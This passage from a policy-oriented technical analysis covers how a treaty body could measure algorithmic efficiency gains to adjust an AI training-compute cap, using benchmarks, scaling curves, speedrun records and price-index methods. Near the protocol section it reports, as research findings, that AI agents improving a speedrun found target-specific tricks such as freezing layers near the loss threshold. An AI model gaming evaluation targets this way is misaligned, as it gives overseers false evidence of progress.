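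Scher and the critic ended up with similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the lowest-compute model to reach 65 would use about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirteenth as much. That is still a fall several times faster than 3x a year, though the critic distrusted the method and expected real catch-up to be slower than it measured.

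A more basic weakness is that the method picks out extreme values. When Epoch AI underestimates a model's compute, the model becomes a record holder and shifts the trend line, whereas a model whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the analysis. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year because of a couple of wrong entries, which he later corrected. The choice of developers has a similar effect. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro and found that the compute needed had fallen 50-fold among major developers, but almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A technical body can't dismiss the larger number, since a small developer may have found a more efficient method, but one bad data point could also have produced it.

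A possible compromise is to estimate what nearly the best models achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit a curve to a high percentile of benchmark scores at each amount of pretraining compute, so that no single model determines the result. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, 2,000 of which they tested themselves. They also found a way to choose which models to test that recovers nearly the same curve with about a fifth of the testing budget, which would help a body that has to update E often. The drawback is that a secret developer with an exceptional recipe would, by design, have little influence on the curve.

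### A single scale for many benchmarks

A line through record holders needs a score that means the same thing for old and new models, and few benchmarks stay useful for long enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this by joining many benchmarks into one capability index, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and that these determine the score:

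score = sigmoid(slope × (C − difficulty))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o, with a capability of 1.77, would score 33%, and GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, would score 88%.

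The researchers start with 1,324 published scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and find the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. Each model needs scores on at least four benchmarks. Since only differences in capability affect the scores, the researchers fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

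To get from capability to efficiency, they relate each model's capability to its training compute:

C = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. They estimate k from families of models that share a recipe and differ in size, so that better methods can't explain the differences within a family. With k fixed, they calculate b for every model and see how fast it rises among the most capable models of each date. The logarithm is the natural one, so for a technical body the conversion is:

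E = e^((b now − b in the reference year) / k)

The published averages are k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6x.

Almost all the results depend on k, which the main analysis estimates from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The table shows the results when k is estimated from only one family. Its last column applies the gain among the most efficient models to a cap of 10^24 effective FLOP, because a ban has to work even when developers use the best methods available.

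| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Gain among the most capable models (95% interval) | Gain among the most efficient models | Cap in FLOP after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) | 8x | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) | 4x | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) | 30x | 3.3 × 10^22 |

(The published inputs are rounded, so the last row doesn't reproduce exactly.) A small k means that more compute improves capability only a little, so better methods must explain more of the observed improvement. The result is very sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. After two years, a gain of 4x a year puts the cap at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and a gain of 20x a year puts it at 2.5 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft treaty requires any report. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found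 no good reason to exclude it. As far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller models in that family.

They also tried other ways to derive a rate from the same index. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7x a year at the frontier of capability and 3.5x among the most efficient models. These estimates are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the improvement from methods is attributed to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20x. A version of Scher's approach, applied to narrow bands of capability, gives rates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. The index is a better measure of capability than a single benchmark, but using it doesn't settle how to divide progress between compute and methods.

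Adding more estimates doesn't necessarily help either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four published rates into one of about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The pooled rate looks much more precise, but it relies most on an estimate of how fast the compute needed to run a model is falling. A cap on training should be based on the compute needed to train a model, which can fall at a different speed.

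The formula makes two further simplifications that matter for a cap. It assumes better methods raise b but don't change k, so a new technique saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. The researchers say they don't have enough data to test this. The formula also reduces capability to one number, although models specialise. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognising places in images. If the parties mainly fear one skill, such as AI research, E for that skill could be well above the E that the index gives.

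### Saturated tests, leaked questions and the choice of harness

All three methods share the faults of the benchmarks they use. A benchmark is informative only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, went from mostly unsolved to almost completely solved in 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of the problems at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set between them and cut it from 50 problems to 43.

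The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Near 0%, a large improvement in capability barely changes the score. Near 100%, one question can greatly change the estimated capability. A perfect score by itself would imply infinite capability, but in practice the other benchmarks in the index constrain the estimate. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests because few models do well on them yet.

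Saturation is less of a problem for a cap below the frontier, because a test on which the best models of 2026 score near the maximum may still distinguish between small models near a ceiling fixed in mid-2025. But the questions and answers of older tests have had more time to spread across the internet and into training data, and developers have had more time to learn which kinds of training raise the score. A small model can then match the reference model on the test without matching it elsewhere, and the body would overestimate E.

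The index allows a rough check for this. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from recent benchmarks that leading laboratories report in their announcements and from recent benchmarks that no laboratory reports. If developers were tuning their models for the reported benchmarks, those benchmarks should give higher estimates. They did, by 0.12 units, a difference small enough to be chance. With k at 0.168, however, 0.12 units are equivalent to e^(0.12/0.168), or about twice the compute. E would therefore be about twice what it should be if today's models have this advantage and models in the reference year did not. If both have it to the same degree, it cancels out.

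Mathematics tests may be especially likely to overstate general progress. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a competition mathematics test, the shared gain rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the gap in efficiency between models of the same developer rose from 41x to 186x. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. A model trained hard on mathematics may really be better at it, so this needn't involve cheating, but an E calculated from such tests would still overstate progress in other areas.

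The way testers run a model can matter as much as the questions. During a test, software called a harness presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions and manages what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If ARC-AGI-3 had a slope of 3, as in the earlier example, the lower score would place Astra 0.2 units above the test's difficulty and the higher one 2.3 units above it. The most capable models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so the change of harness would look like almost four years of progress.

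Published scores often mix such set-ups. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but most of the 38 in the index come from outside sources, which often test different models in different ways. Where a model has results from several set-ups, the index takes the highest. Scher's method has the same problem at its thresholds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 on his index with extended reasoning and 41 without it, so it didn't count as a record holder at 50 in either mode, or at 45 without extended reasoning.

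The foundation uses results from its standard harness to compare models. For a cap, a standard harness may understate what a model can do if somebody builds a better one. The body could instead test both old and new models with the best harness available at the time of testing. An improvement in harnesses that helps both equally would then leave E unchanged. The body would need working copies of the reference-year models, because nobody can tell from a score published in 2025 how a model from that year would do with the tools of 2026, or on questions written later.

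## Estimating efficiency by repeating training runs

The technical body could also train models itself. It would train models with an old recipe and a new one under the same conditions, and compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same result. This avoids the selection problem that Whitfill identified in published models, because the body decides how much compute each recipe gets. But the body still has to choose the target result, the size of the runs and how carefully to tune each recipe, and each of these choices can change the estimate severalfold.

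### An early measurement on image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this method on AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In their version, the correct label was among AlexNet's top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. They trained newer open-source models from scratch and counted the operations each had used by the time it reached that accuracy:

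compute = operations per image × images per pass × passes through the data

By 2019, the most efficient model, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44x less compute than AlexNet. The estimate for this model relies on training figures from its developers. It needed 22x fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7x a year.

The 44x gain depends on where AlexNet's run ended. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. The last 28 passes used almost a third of the compute and added 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped after 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30x. A reference run that continues long after its progress has slowed makes every later recipe look more efficient. The yearly rate of improvement varied less than the total gain. For the higher accuracy of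 a later model, ResNet-50, the gain was 10x in four years, a doubling every 17 months.

Tuning affected the estimate even more. The learning rate controls how far a model's parameters move at each step, and developers usually lower it during a run. Hernandez and Brown smoothed this schedule for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x without meaningfully changing final accuracy. Without that change, the headline figure might have been closer to 11x or 22x. They note that only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet's accuracy, which put the newer models at a disadvantage. Still, the example shows how much a minor setting can change an estimate of E.

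### How the gain depends on the size of the run

A figure such as 44x gives the gain at one level of performance, but the body needs the gain at the size of the cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old recipe reaches some loss with compute C, the new recipe reaches the same loss with C / f(C).

Suppose that each recipe's loss, measured from the floor that no model can get below, falls as a power of compute:

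old recipe: loss = a × C^−α

new recipe: loss = b × C^−β

A larger exponent means that extra compute helps more. To find f(C), give the old recipe C and the new one C / f, and set the two losses equal:

a × C^−α = b × (C / f)^−β

(C / f)^β = (b / a) × C^α

C / f = (b / a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

f(C) = (a / b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the new recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If β is larger than α, the power is positive and the gain grows with the size of the run. Each time compute doubles, the new recipe's loss falls by a larger proportion than the old one's, so the old recipe needs a growing multiple of the new recipe's compute to reach the same loss.

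For a cap, C is the compute the parties allowed with the reference year's methods. In the running example, C is 10^24 FLOP, so E is f(10^24) and the cap is 10^24 / f(10^24) FLOP.

Hans Gundlach and his colleagues fitted such curves to a small modern transformer and to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and was a standard design before the transformer. They found a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the transformer. With these values, the formula gives the following gains.

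| Compute of the LSTM run | Gain from using the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7x |
| 10^18 FLOP | 26x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 90x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 340x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,200x |

Suppose the LSTM were the reference recipe, and the body measured a 7x gain from the transformer at 10^16 FLOP and assumed the gain was the same at every scale. It would set the cap at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But on these curves, a transformer needs only 8 × 10^20 FLOP to match an LSTM trained with 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would be about 170 times too high.

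A small test can even favour the wrong recipe. The fitted curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, and below that size the LSTM would do better. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some future algorithm might likewise do worse in small runs and better in large ones. The body should therefore look for new recipes whose fitted curves are steeper, even if they save little compute at the sizes it can test.

### What the controlled experiments found

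Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, replacing one part of a recipe with an older version and leaving the rest unchanged. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

Most changes saved less than 2x. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from applying normalisation before each layer instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Using AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer gave 1.67x, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x. A newer activation function, the operation that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships, gave 1.17x. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

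Multiplying the separate estimates overstates the total gain. Their product, including the step from the LSTM to an early transformer, is 21.7x, but when the team compared the complete modern recipe with the LSTM, the gain was 7.9x. Multiplication also predicts a gain of 3.55x from the four changes they reversed to recreate an early transformer, but together those changes were worth 1.33x. Their explanation is that the parts of a recipe suit one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping in one old part exaggerates how much the new part contributes.

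A body that multiplied published gains for individual techniques could make the same mistake. With an E of 21.7, it would set the cap at 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, whereas a test of the whole recipe would put it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Whole-recipe tests also leave some uncertainty. The 1.33x figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, but making the same comparison with individual training runs gives 2.7x.

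The team then trained each architecture at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. The transformers' advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. The early and modern transformers had almost the same slope, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, and changing the optimizer barely affected it. The team concludes that most inventions since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

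That is a reasonable reading of the data, but setting a cap requires more precision. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, the gain grows as C^0.043 under the formula, so it would double between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. A difference in slope that is negligible in the experiment could therefore halve the cap.

The second large scale-dependent change was the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. Many had been following a 2020 rule that made large models too big for the amount of text they learned from. The team calculated the waste from published scaling laws and did no new training for this part. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, following the old rule takes 3.7 times as much compute as following the corrected one, and the same formula gives about 18 times as much at 10^24 FLOP. It is unclear how many developers followed the old rule.

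With these pieces, the team tried to account for the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023. At small scale, they could explain less than 100x, even after adding estimates from other studies for better data, for better ways of splitting text into units and for designs that use only part of the model for each word. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023, they reconstructed 3,360x:

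352x (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7x (balancing size and data) × 2.6x (everything else)

An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gave 6,930x. The remaining 6.5x gap could come from better data, inventions the team didn't test, or errors in the slopes.

Errors in the slopes are a serious possibility because the extrapolation is so long. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per unit of text, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 figure requires extending the curves to runs 65,000 times larger, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require extending them to runs five million times larger. The curves fit the measured points very well, but when the team varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25%, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

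The phrase "at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP" could refer to the old recipe's compute or the new recipe's. The formal definition of f(C) uses the old recipe's, but the 352x appears to use the new recipe's. The choice matters a lot when the gain depends on scale. On the published curves, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer gives a gain of roughly 1,400x if the transformer has 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and 230x if the LSTM does. The parties define the cap by what the old recipe could do, so the body needs the smaller number.

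### A public contest with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun is an ongoing public version of this experiment. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The target comes from Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lets contestants change almost anything except the streams of training and test text. They must also submit enough repeated runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

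METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the best run took about 86 seconds. In May 2026, three Yale students lowered the record to 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, *modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). Over two years, the record run has become 33x faster, or 5.8x a year.

This rate is a poor guide to E, mainly because the starting point was out of date. METR attributes 6.7x of the speedup to techniques that contestants took from existing papers and software, 3.0x to adaptations of existing ideas, and only 1.6x to ideas that began in the contest. Most of the first 20 records came from catching up with what researchers elsewhere already knew. In a later analysis, METR (2026) looked separately at the records since January 2025, which it considers mostly original. Over those 15 months, training time fell by 57%, a speedup of about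 2x a year.

The contest also measures time rather than operations. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type. Three of the first ten came from spreading the optimizer's work across the chips, upgrading the software and storing numbers in a shorter format. Together they made training 1.3x faster without obviously reducing the number of operations. But most of the speedup seems to come from doing less computation, since by February 2025 the training time had fallen 15-fold and the amount of training text almost 14-fold. METR cites separate analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach that both estimate FLOP efficiency has improved about 1.6x to 1.7x a year since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019.

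The speedrun has two other limits as evidence for setting a cap. Its rules fix the training data, so it can't measure improvements in data, which may be the larger part of E. Its runs are also very small. The February 2025 recipe used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly two million times less than 10^24. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scales. He reports that the October 2024 recipe, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 on a reasoning test at 2.5x lower cost than Karpathy's baseline. At the original size, that month's recipe was about 3.5x faster than the baseline. The comparisons use different measures, but they suggest that part of the gain disappeared with scale. But developers have since used the Muon optimizer, which began in the speedrun, to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

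The speedrun is also evidence that this research can be cheap. METR estimates that all records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000. Two leading contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. METR warns that the labour figure is very uncertain and probably too low, partly because it leaves out the research that contestants borrowed. Even so, a record attempt needs only eight chips, half the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

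### A protocol for the technical body

The body could turn these lessons into a standard procedure, which would need a fixed reference recipe, training runs of increasing size, equal tuning budgets and a sealed test set.

The reference recipe should be the most efficient one available in the reference year, because a new recipe can show rapid progress against one reference and none against another. The body would store the code, the training data and the exact software, so that later improvements don't end up in the old recipe. Hernandez and Brown, for example, believe that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial values than the original, which would have made the old recipe look more efficient than it was.

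The body would then train both recipes at a series of sizes, starting at 10^18 FLOP and increasing tenfold each time, and fit a curve to each recipe's results. This gives the slopes as well as the gain at each size and makes the result less dependent on a single target. At each size, the body should use the best result that any run reached with that much compute, so that a run that went on too long doesn't distort the comparison as AlexNet's did.

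Both recipes need the same amount of tuning. If the body tunes the old recipe badly, it overestimates E, and if it tunes the new one badly, it underestimates E and sets the cap too high. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, using 5% of the full training text for each trial. These trials add about 40% to the compute needed for one full run at each size.

Even this may not be enough. For the LSTM, a 2017 study had recommended dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the team's curve for LSTMs, that equals about an 8x difference in compute. The team turned dropout off, but they admit that some untested combination of settings could narrow the gap between the old recipe and the new. Automated tuning may help. The AI company Prime Intellect had AI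 agents work on a version of the speedrun and released logs from about 10,000 runs. It found the agents very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but poor at coming up with new ideas. The body could give such agents the same budget to tune each recipe.

The test set has to stay secret because people are likely to tune for a known target. When METR set AI agents to improve a speedrun record, the raw scores overstated their progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but these vanished when METR repeated the runs. Other agents found real improvements, but also tricks that depended on the exact target, such as freezing part of the model once its loss was within 0.001 of 3.28. The speedrun's maintainer said he would reject that trick as brittle. Developers who submit recipes to the body shouldn't know which text or questions it will use, or at which levels it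 will compare the curves.

Loss alone won't be enough to compare recipes that differ in their data or in how they split text into units, because loss depends on both. The body would also need sealed questions that test the capabilities the parties care about. Small models would fail nearly all of these questions, so they would be informative only for models near the top of the ladder, after the body has applied each recipe's post-training.

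MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the body trains a model of each size three times to average out noise and spends another 40% of the cost of a run on tuning. Each step of the ladder then costs as much as 3.4 runs. The table gives the cost of two ladders that reach the same size. Its last column assumes the two slopes differ as much as the LSTM's and the transformer's, and that the body gets the difference wrong by 25%.

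| Largest run | Compute cost for both recipes | Possible error in E at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | $7,600 | 1.6x |
| 10^22 FLOP | $76,000 | 1.4x |
| 10^23 FLOP | $760,000 | 1.2x |
| 10^24 FLOP | $7.6 million | none from extrapolation |

Post-training and staff would cost extra. A team of ten would cost $3 million a year at the $300,000 salary that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher. That is still a small sum for an agreement between governments, so cost is unlikely to stop the body from testing at full scale. Time needn't be an obstacle either, since a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 12 days on 1,000 H100 chips, scaling up from MIRI's estimate for 16.

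The cost also falls after the first year if the body keeps the trained reference models, because it pays for their ladder, about $3.8 million, only once. Later, it only has to train each new recipe until it matches the reference. If E is 9, that takes 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the top of the ladder, and the new recipe's whole ladder costs about $420,000.

The larger runs would need an exemption from the treaty. Once the body has lowered the cap, training the reference recipe with 10^24 FLOP exceeds it, even though the resulting model is exactly as capable as the parties agreed to allow. The body would also often test techniques that aren't on the approved list. The draft leaves room for exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, and MIRI's team could presumably extend them to these tests.

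The exemption should be narrow, because the tests could create the kind of model that the treaty forbids. If the body trained both recipes with 10^24 FLOP and E were 9, the new recipe would produce a model with 9 × 10^24 effective FLOP. The body should instead start the new recipe with the smallest run on the ladder and stop as soon as it matches the reference.

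## Combining many measurements into one index

Suppose the technical body finds that the best new recipe needs a twentieth of the reference recipe's compute to reach a given level in mathematics, but half of it to reach a given level in writing. Both results may be accurate, but the formula for the cap takes only one value of E. Statistical offices have the same problem every month, when televisions get cheaper, bread gets more expensive and the public wants one figure for inflation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes an international manual for them. According to the IMF's *Introduction* to the underlying theory, experts don't agree on which method is right. The offices can still publish one figure because they settle on conventions. A technical body would need conventions too, and the choice of some of them can change the cap severalfold.

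### Three formulas and three caps

A price index compares the cost of the same basket of goods at two dates. A Laspeyres index uses the basket that households bought in the earlier period, and a Paasche index uses the one they bought in the later period:

Laspeyres = cost of the old basket at new prices / cost of the old basket at old prices

Paasche = cost of the new basket at new prices / cost of the new basket at old prices

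Neither basket is more representative than the other, so the Fisher index takes the geometric average of the two results:

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The economist Erwin Diewert calls such indices superlative because they match the true change in the cost of living under a wide range of assumptions about how people shop.

In a price index for training, the compute needed to reach a skill takes the place of a price, and the basket is a set of training runs, each aimed at one skill. E measures how far the compute needed has fallen, so it is the inverse of the index.

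If a developer spent 10^24 FLOP in the reference year, half on a mathematics model and half on a writing model, equally good models would take 2.5 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP with the new recipe, or 2.75 × 10^23 in total. This Laspeyres comparison gives an E of 3.6, the harmonic mean of the two efficiency gains, 20 and 2. If a developer instead spends 5 × 10^22 FLOP on each model today, those models would have taken 10^24 and 10^23 FLOP in the reference year, 11 times as much in total. This Paasche comparison gives an E of 11, the arithmetic mean of the gains. The Fisher version is √(3.6 × 11), or 6.3, their geometric mean.

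The table also lists the largest and smallest gains. Its last column shows each cap multiplied by 20, which is the effective compute a lawful run could devote to mathematics.

| Rule | E | Cap in FLOP | Effective compute for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 20 | 5 × 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Arithmetic mean (Paasche) | 11 | 9.1 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Geometric mean (Fisher) | 6.3 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
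| Harmonic mean (Laspeyres) | 3.6 | 2.75 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| Smallest gain | 2 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^25 |

The choice among the three averages alone can change the cap by up to a factor of three. The geometric mean sets the cap 3.2 times too high for mathematics and 3.2 times too low for writing, even though it looks like a fair compromise.

The comparison with shopping also fails because the costs of groceries add up, whereas one training run produces one model with all its skills. With the new recipe, a model that matches the reference in both skills takes half the old compute, and a model that matches it only in mathematics takes a twentieth. No single run corresponds to any of the averages. The body should use the largest gain if either skill is dangerous by itself, but the smallest gain is enough if the danger arises only when a model has both. An average makes sense when the parties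 can't say which skills matter, because it spreads the error among the skills.

Weights matter as much as the formula. John Maynard Keynes criticised unweighted price indices for ignoring how much people spend on each product, and statistical offices now take their weights from household spending. Nobody can look up how much each skill of an AI model contributes to a catastrophe, so the parties would have to negotiate the weights. With 80% of the weight on mathematics, the geometric mean gives an E of 12.6 and a cap of 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP. With 20%, it gives an E of 3.2 and a cap of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about four times as high. The body could instead base its weights on what developers train for, but developers tend to shift towards skills that have become easier to train, just as shoppers shift towards products that have become cheaper. Up-to-date weights would therefore favour the skills with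 the largest gains and produce a higher E.

The choice of formula matters little in most price statistics, because the Fisher index and its main alternatives usually give similar results. The IMF notes that this no longer holds when prices are missing or fluctuate severely. Training efficiency has both problems, because one gain can be 20x while another is 2x, and some skills have no reference-year equivalent of a price, as discussed below.

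An index can also use different formulas at different levels. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* describes using a geometric mean within small groups of similar products and a fixed basket to combine the groups. A technical body could similarly take the geometric mean of several tests of one skill, where the differences are mostly noise, and then combine the skills using whatever rule the parties have chosen.

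### An ageing reference recipe

The measured rate of progress depends on the recipe used for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of transformers that use only part of the model for each word. The models all have the same design, but each new one gets more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over a "dense" transformer, which uses the whole model for each word, stays at 2x. The gain over the LSTM grows because the runs get larger and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with size.

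If the body measured its trend against a recipe as outdated as the LSTM, it could tighten the cap even though nobody had invented anything. At 63% a year, E would reach 11.5 after five years, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

It is a mistake to measure the gain at a larger size each year instead of always at the 10^24 FLOP that defines the cap. At that fixed size, the gain over an LSTM is very large but the same every year. The body can therefore use an old reference recipe and keep the cap stable, provided that it fixes the scale and doesn't extrapolate from a published growth rate.

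An old reference recipe still causes practical problems. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings may still turn up. Researchers long considered SGD, an older optimizer, inherently worse than the newer Adam for training transformers, until Srećković and colleagues showed in 2025 that the difference is very small with the right settings. If somebody finds better settings for the reference recipe in 2028, the body has to decide whether to count them as part of the old recipe, which lowers E, or as progress, which raises it. Counting them as progress fits the purpose of the cap better, because the parties based their limit on what developers could do at the time.

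### Rebasing and chain drift

Price indices with a fixed starting point become harder to maintain as old products disappear from shops. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends updating the weights at least every five years. The economist Joseph Lowe suggested the same interval in 1823, according to *The Ottawa Group After 30 Years*. A technical body could likewise replace its reference recipe from time to time.

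Suppose E has reached 9, so the cap is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the body makes today's best recipe the new reference and resets E to 1, it must also restate the cap as 1.1 × 10^23 effective FLOP in the new units. Leaving the treaty's original 10^24 in place would immediately let developers train with nine times as much compute.

Switching correctly to the new reference leaves the legal limit unchanged and means the body no longer has to maintain obsolete software. But it also makes earlier mistakes permanent. If E was actually 20 at the time of the switch, the restated cap is 2.2 times too high, and no later comparison with the new reference will reveal the error.

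After a switch, the total gain since the original year is the product of the gains over each period, which economists call chaining. If every link uses the same level of the same skill, the intermediate recipe cancels out:

(reference compute / intermediate compute) × (intermediate compute / compute now) = reference compute / compute now

Errors in a chain of measurements don't cancel if the body measures every link at the same amount of compute and the gains depend on scale. Suppose a 2027 recipe has a 10x gain over the reference, and a 2029 recipe has a further 10x gain over the 2027 one, both measured at 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying them gives an E of 100. But the 2027 recipe needs only 10^23 FLOP to match the reference at 10^24, so the second gain should be measured at 10^23. If gains grow with scale as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, the second gain is only 5.3x at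 that size. E is then 53, and the cap should be 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^22.

Chaining averages causes a different error, which price statisticians call chain drift. When a shop holds a sale, customers stock up and the index falls. When the price returns to normal, they buy less than usual, so the index doesn't fully recover. To test for this, economists add a copy of the first period's data to the end of the series and check whether the index returns to its starting value. The IMF reports that with shop-scanner data, the index often misses that value by a wide margin.

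Measurement error could cause drift in the index of training efficiency. Suppose methods don't change, but a faulty test one year shows a gain of 4x in mathematics and 1x in writing. The arithmetic mean is 2.5. The next year, a correct test gives 0.25x in mathematics and 1x in writing, for a mean of 0.625. Multiplying the two means gives an E of 1.56, so the cap stays a third too low even though the body has corrected its mistake. The harmonic mean gives an E of 0.64 and a cap of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is higher than the original limit. The geometric mean returns E to exactly 1.

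Drift is manageable if somebody checks for it. *"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2021) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tested one of its own chained indices and found only small amounts of drift from 1999 to 2017. A technical body that had kept its original reference models could do better by comparing the newest recipe with them directly every few years. This would matter most after several switches, because errors accumulate. If each link is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, four links together are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3.

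### Which level to measure, and skills with no reference price

Even with one skill and one reference recipe, E depends on the performance level at which the body makes the comparison. Epoch AI found this in a study of about a hundred image classifiers. Older models can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute but might need arbitrarily large amounts to reach a hard one, so progress looks faster when the target is harder. The choice of target could change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten.

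The treaty settles the target for the main cap. But the draft also has a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and the same E may not fit both. If gains grow with scale as quickly as in the example above, an E of 9 at 10^24 FLOP corresponds to an E of only 2.5 at 10^22 FLOP. The body should then lower the reporting threshold to 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the threshold by 9 instead would lower it to 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP and force many more small projects to report.

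A skill is harder to include in the index if no reference-year model had it at any affordable amount of compute. Economists face this problem with new products, which had no price in the earlier period. John Hicks proposed assigning such a product a reservation price for that period, just high enough that nobody would have bought it. Some methods of estimating that price give infinity, which the IMF considers implausible because a finite price is usually enough to deter buyers.

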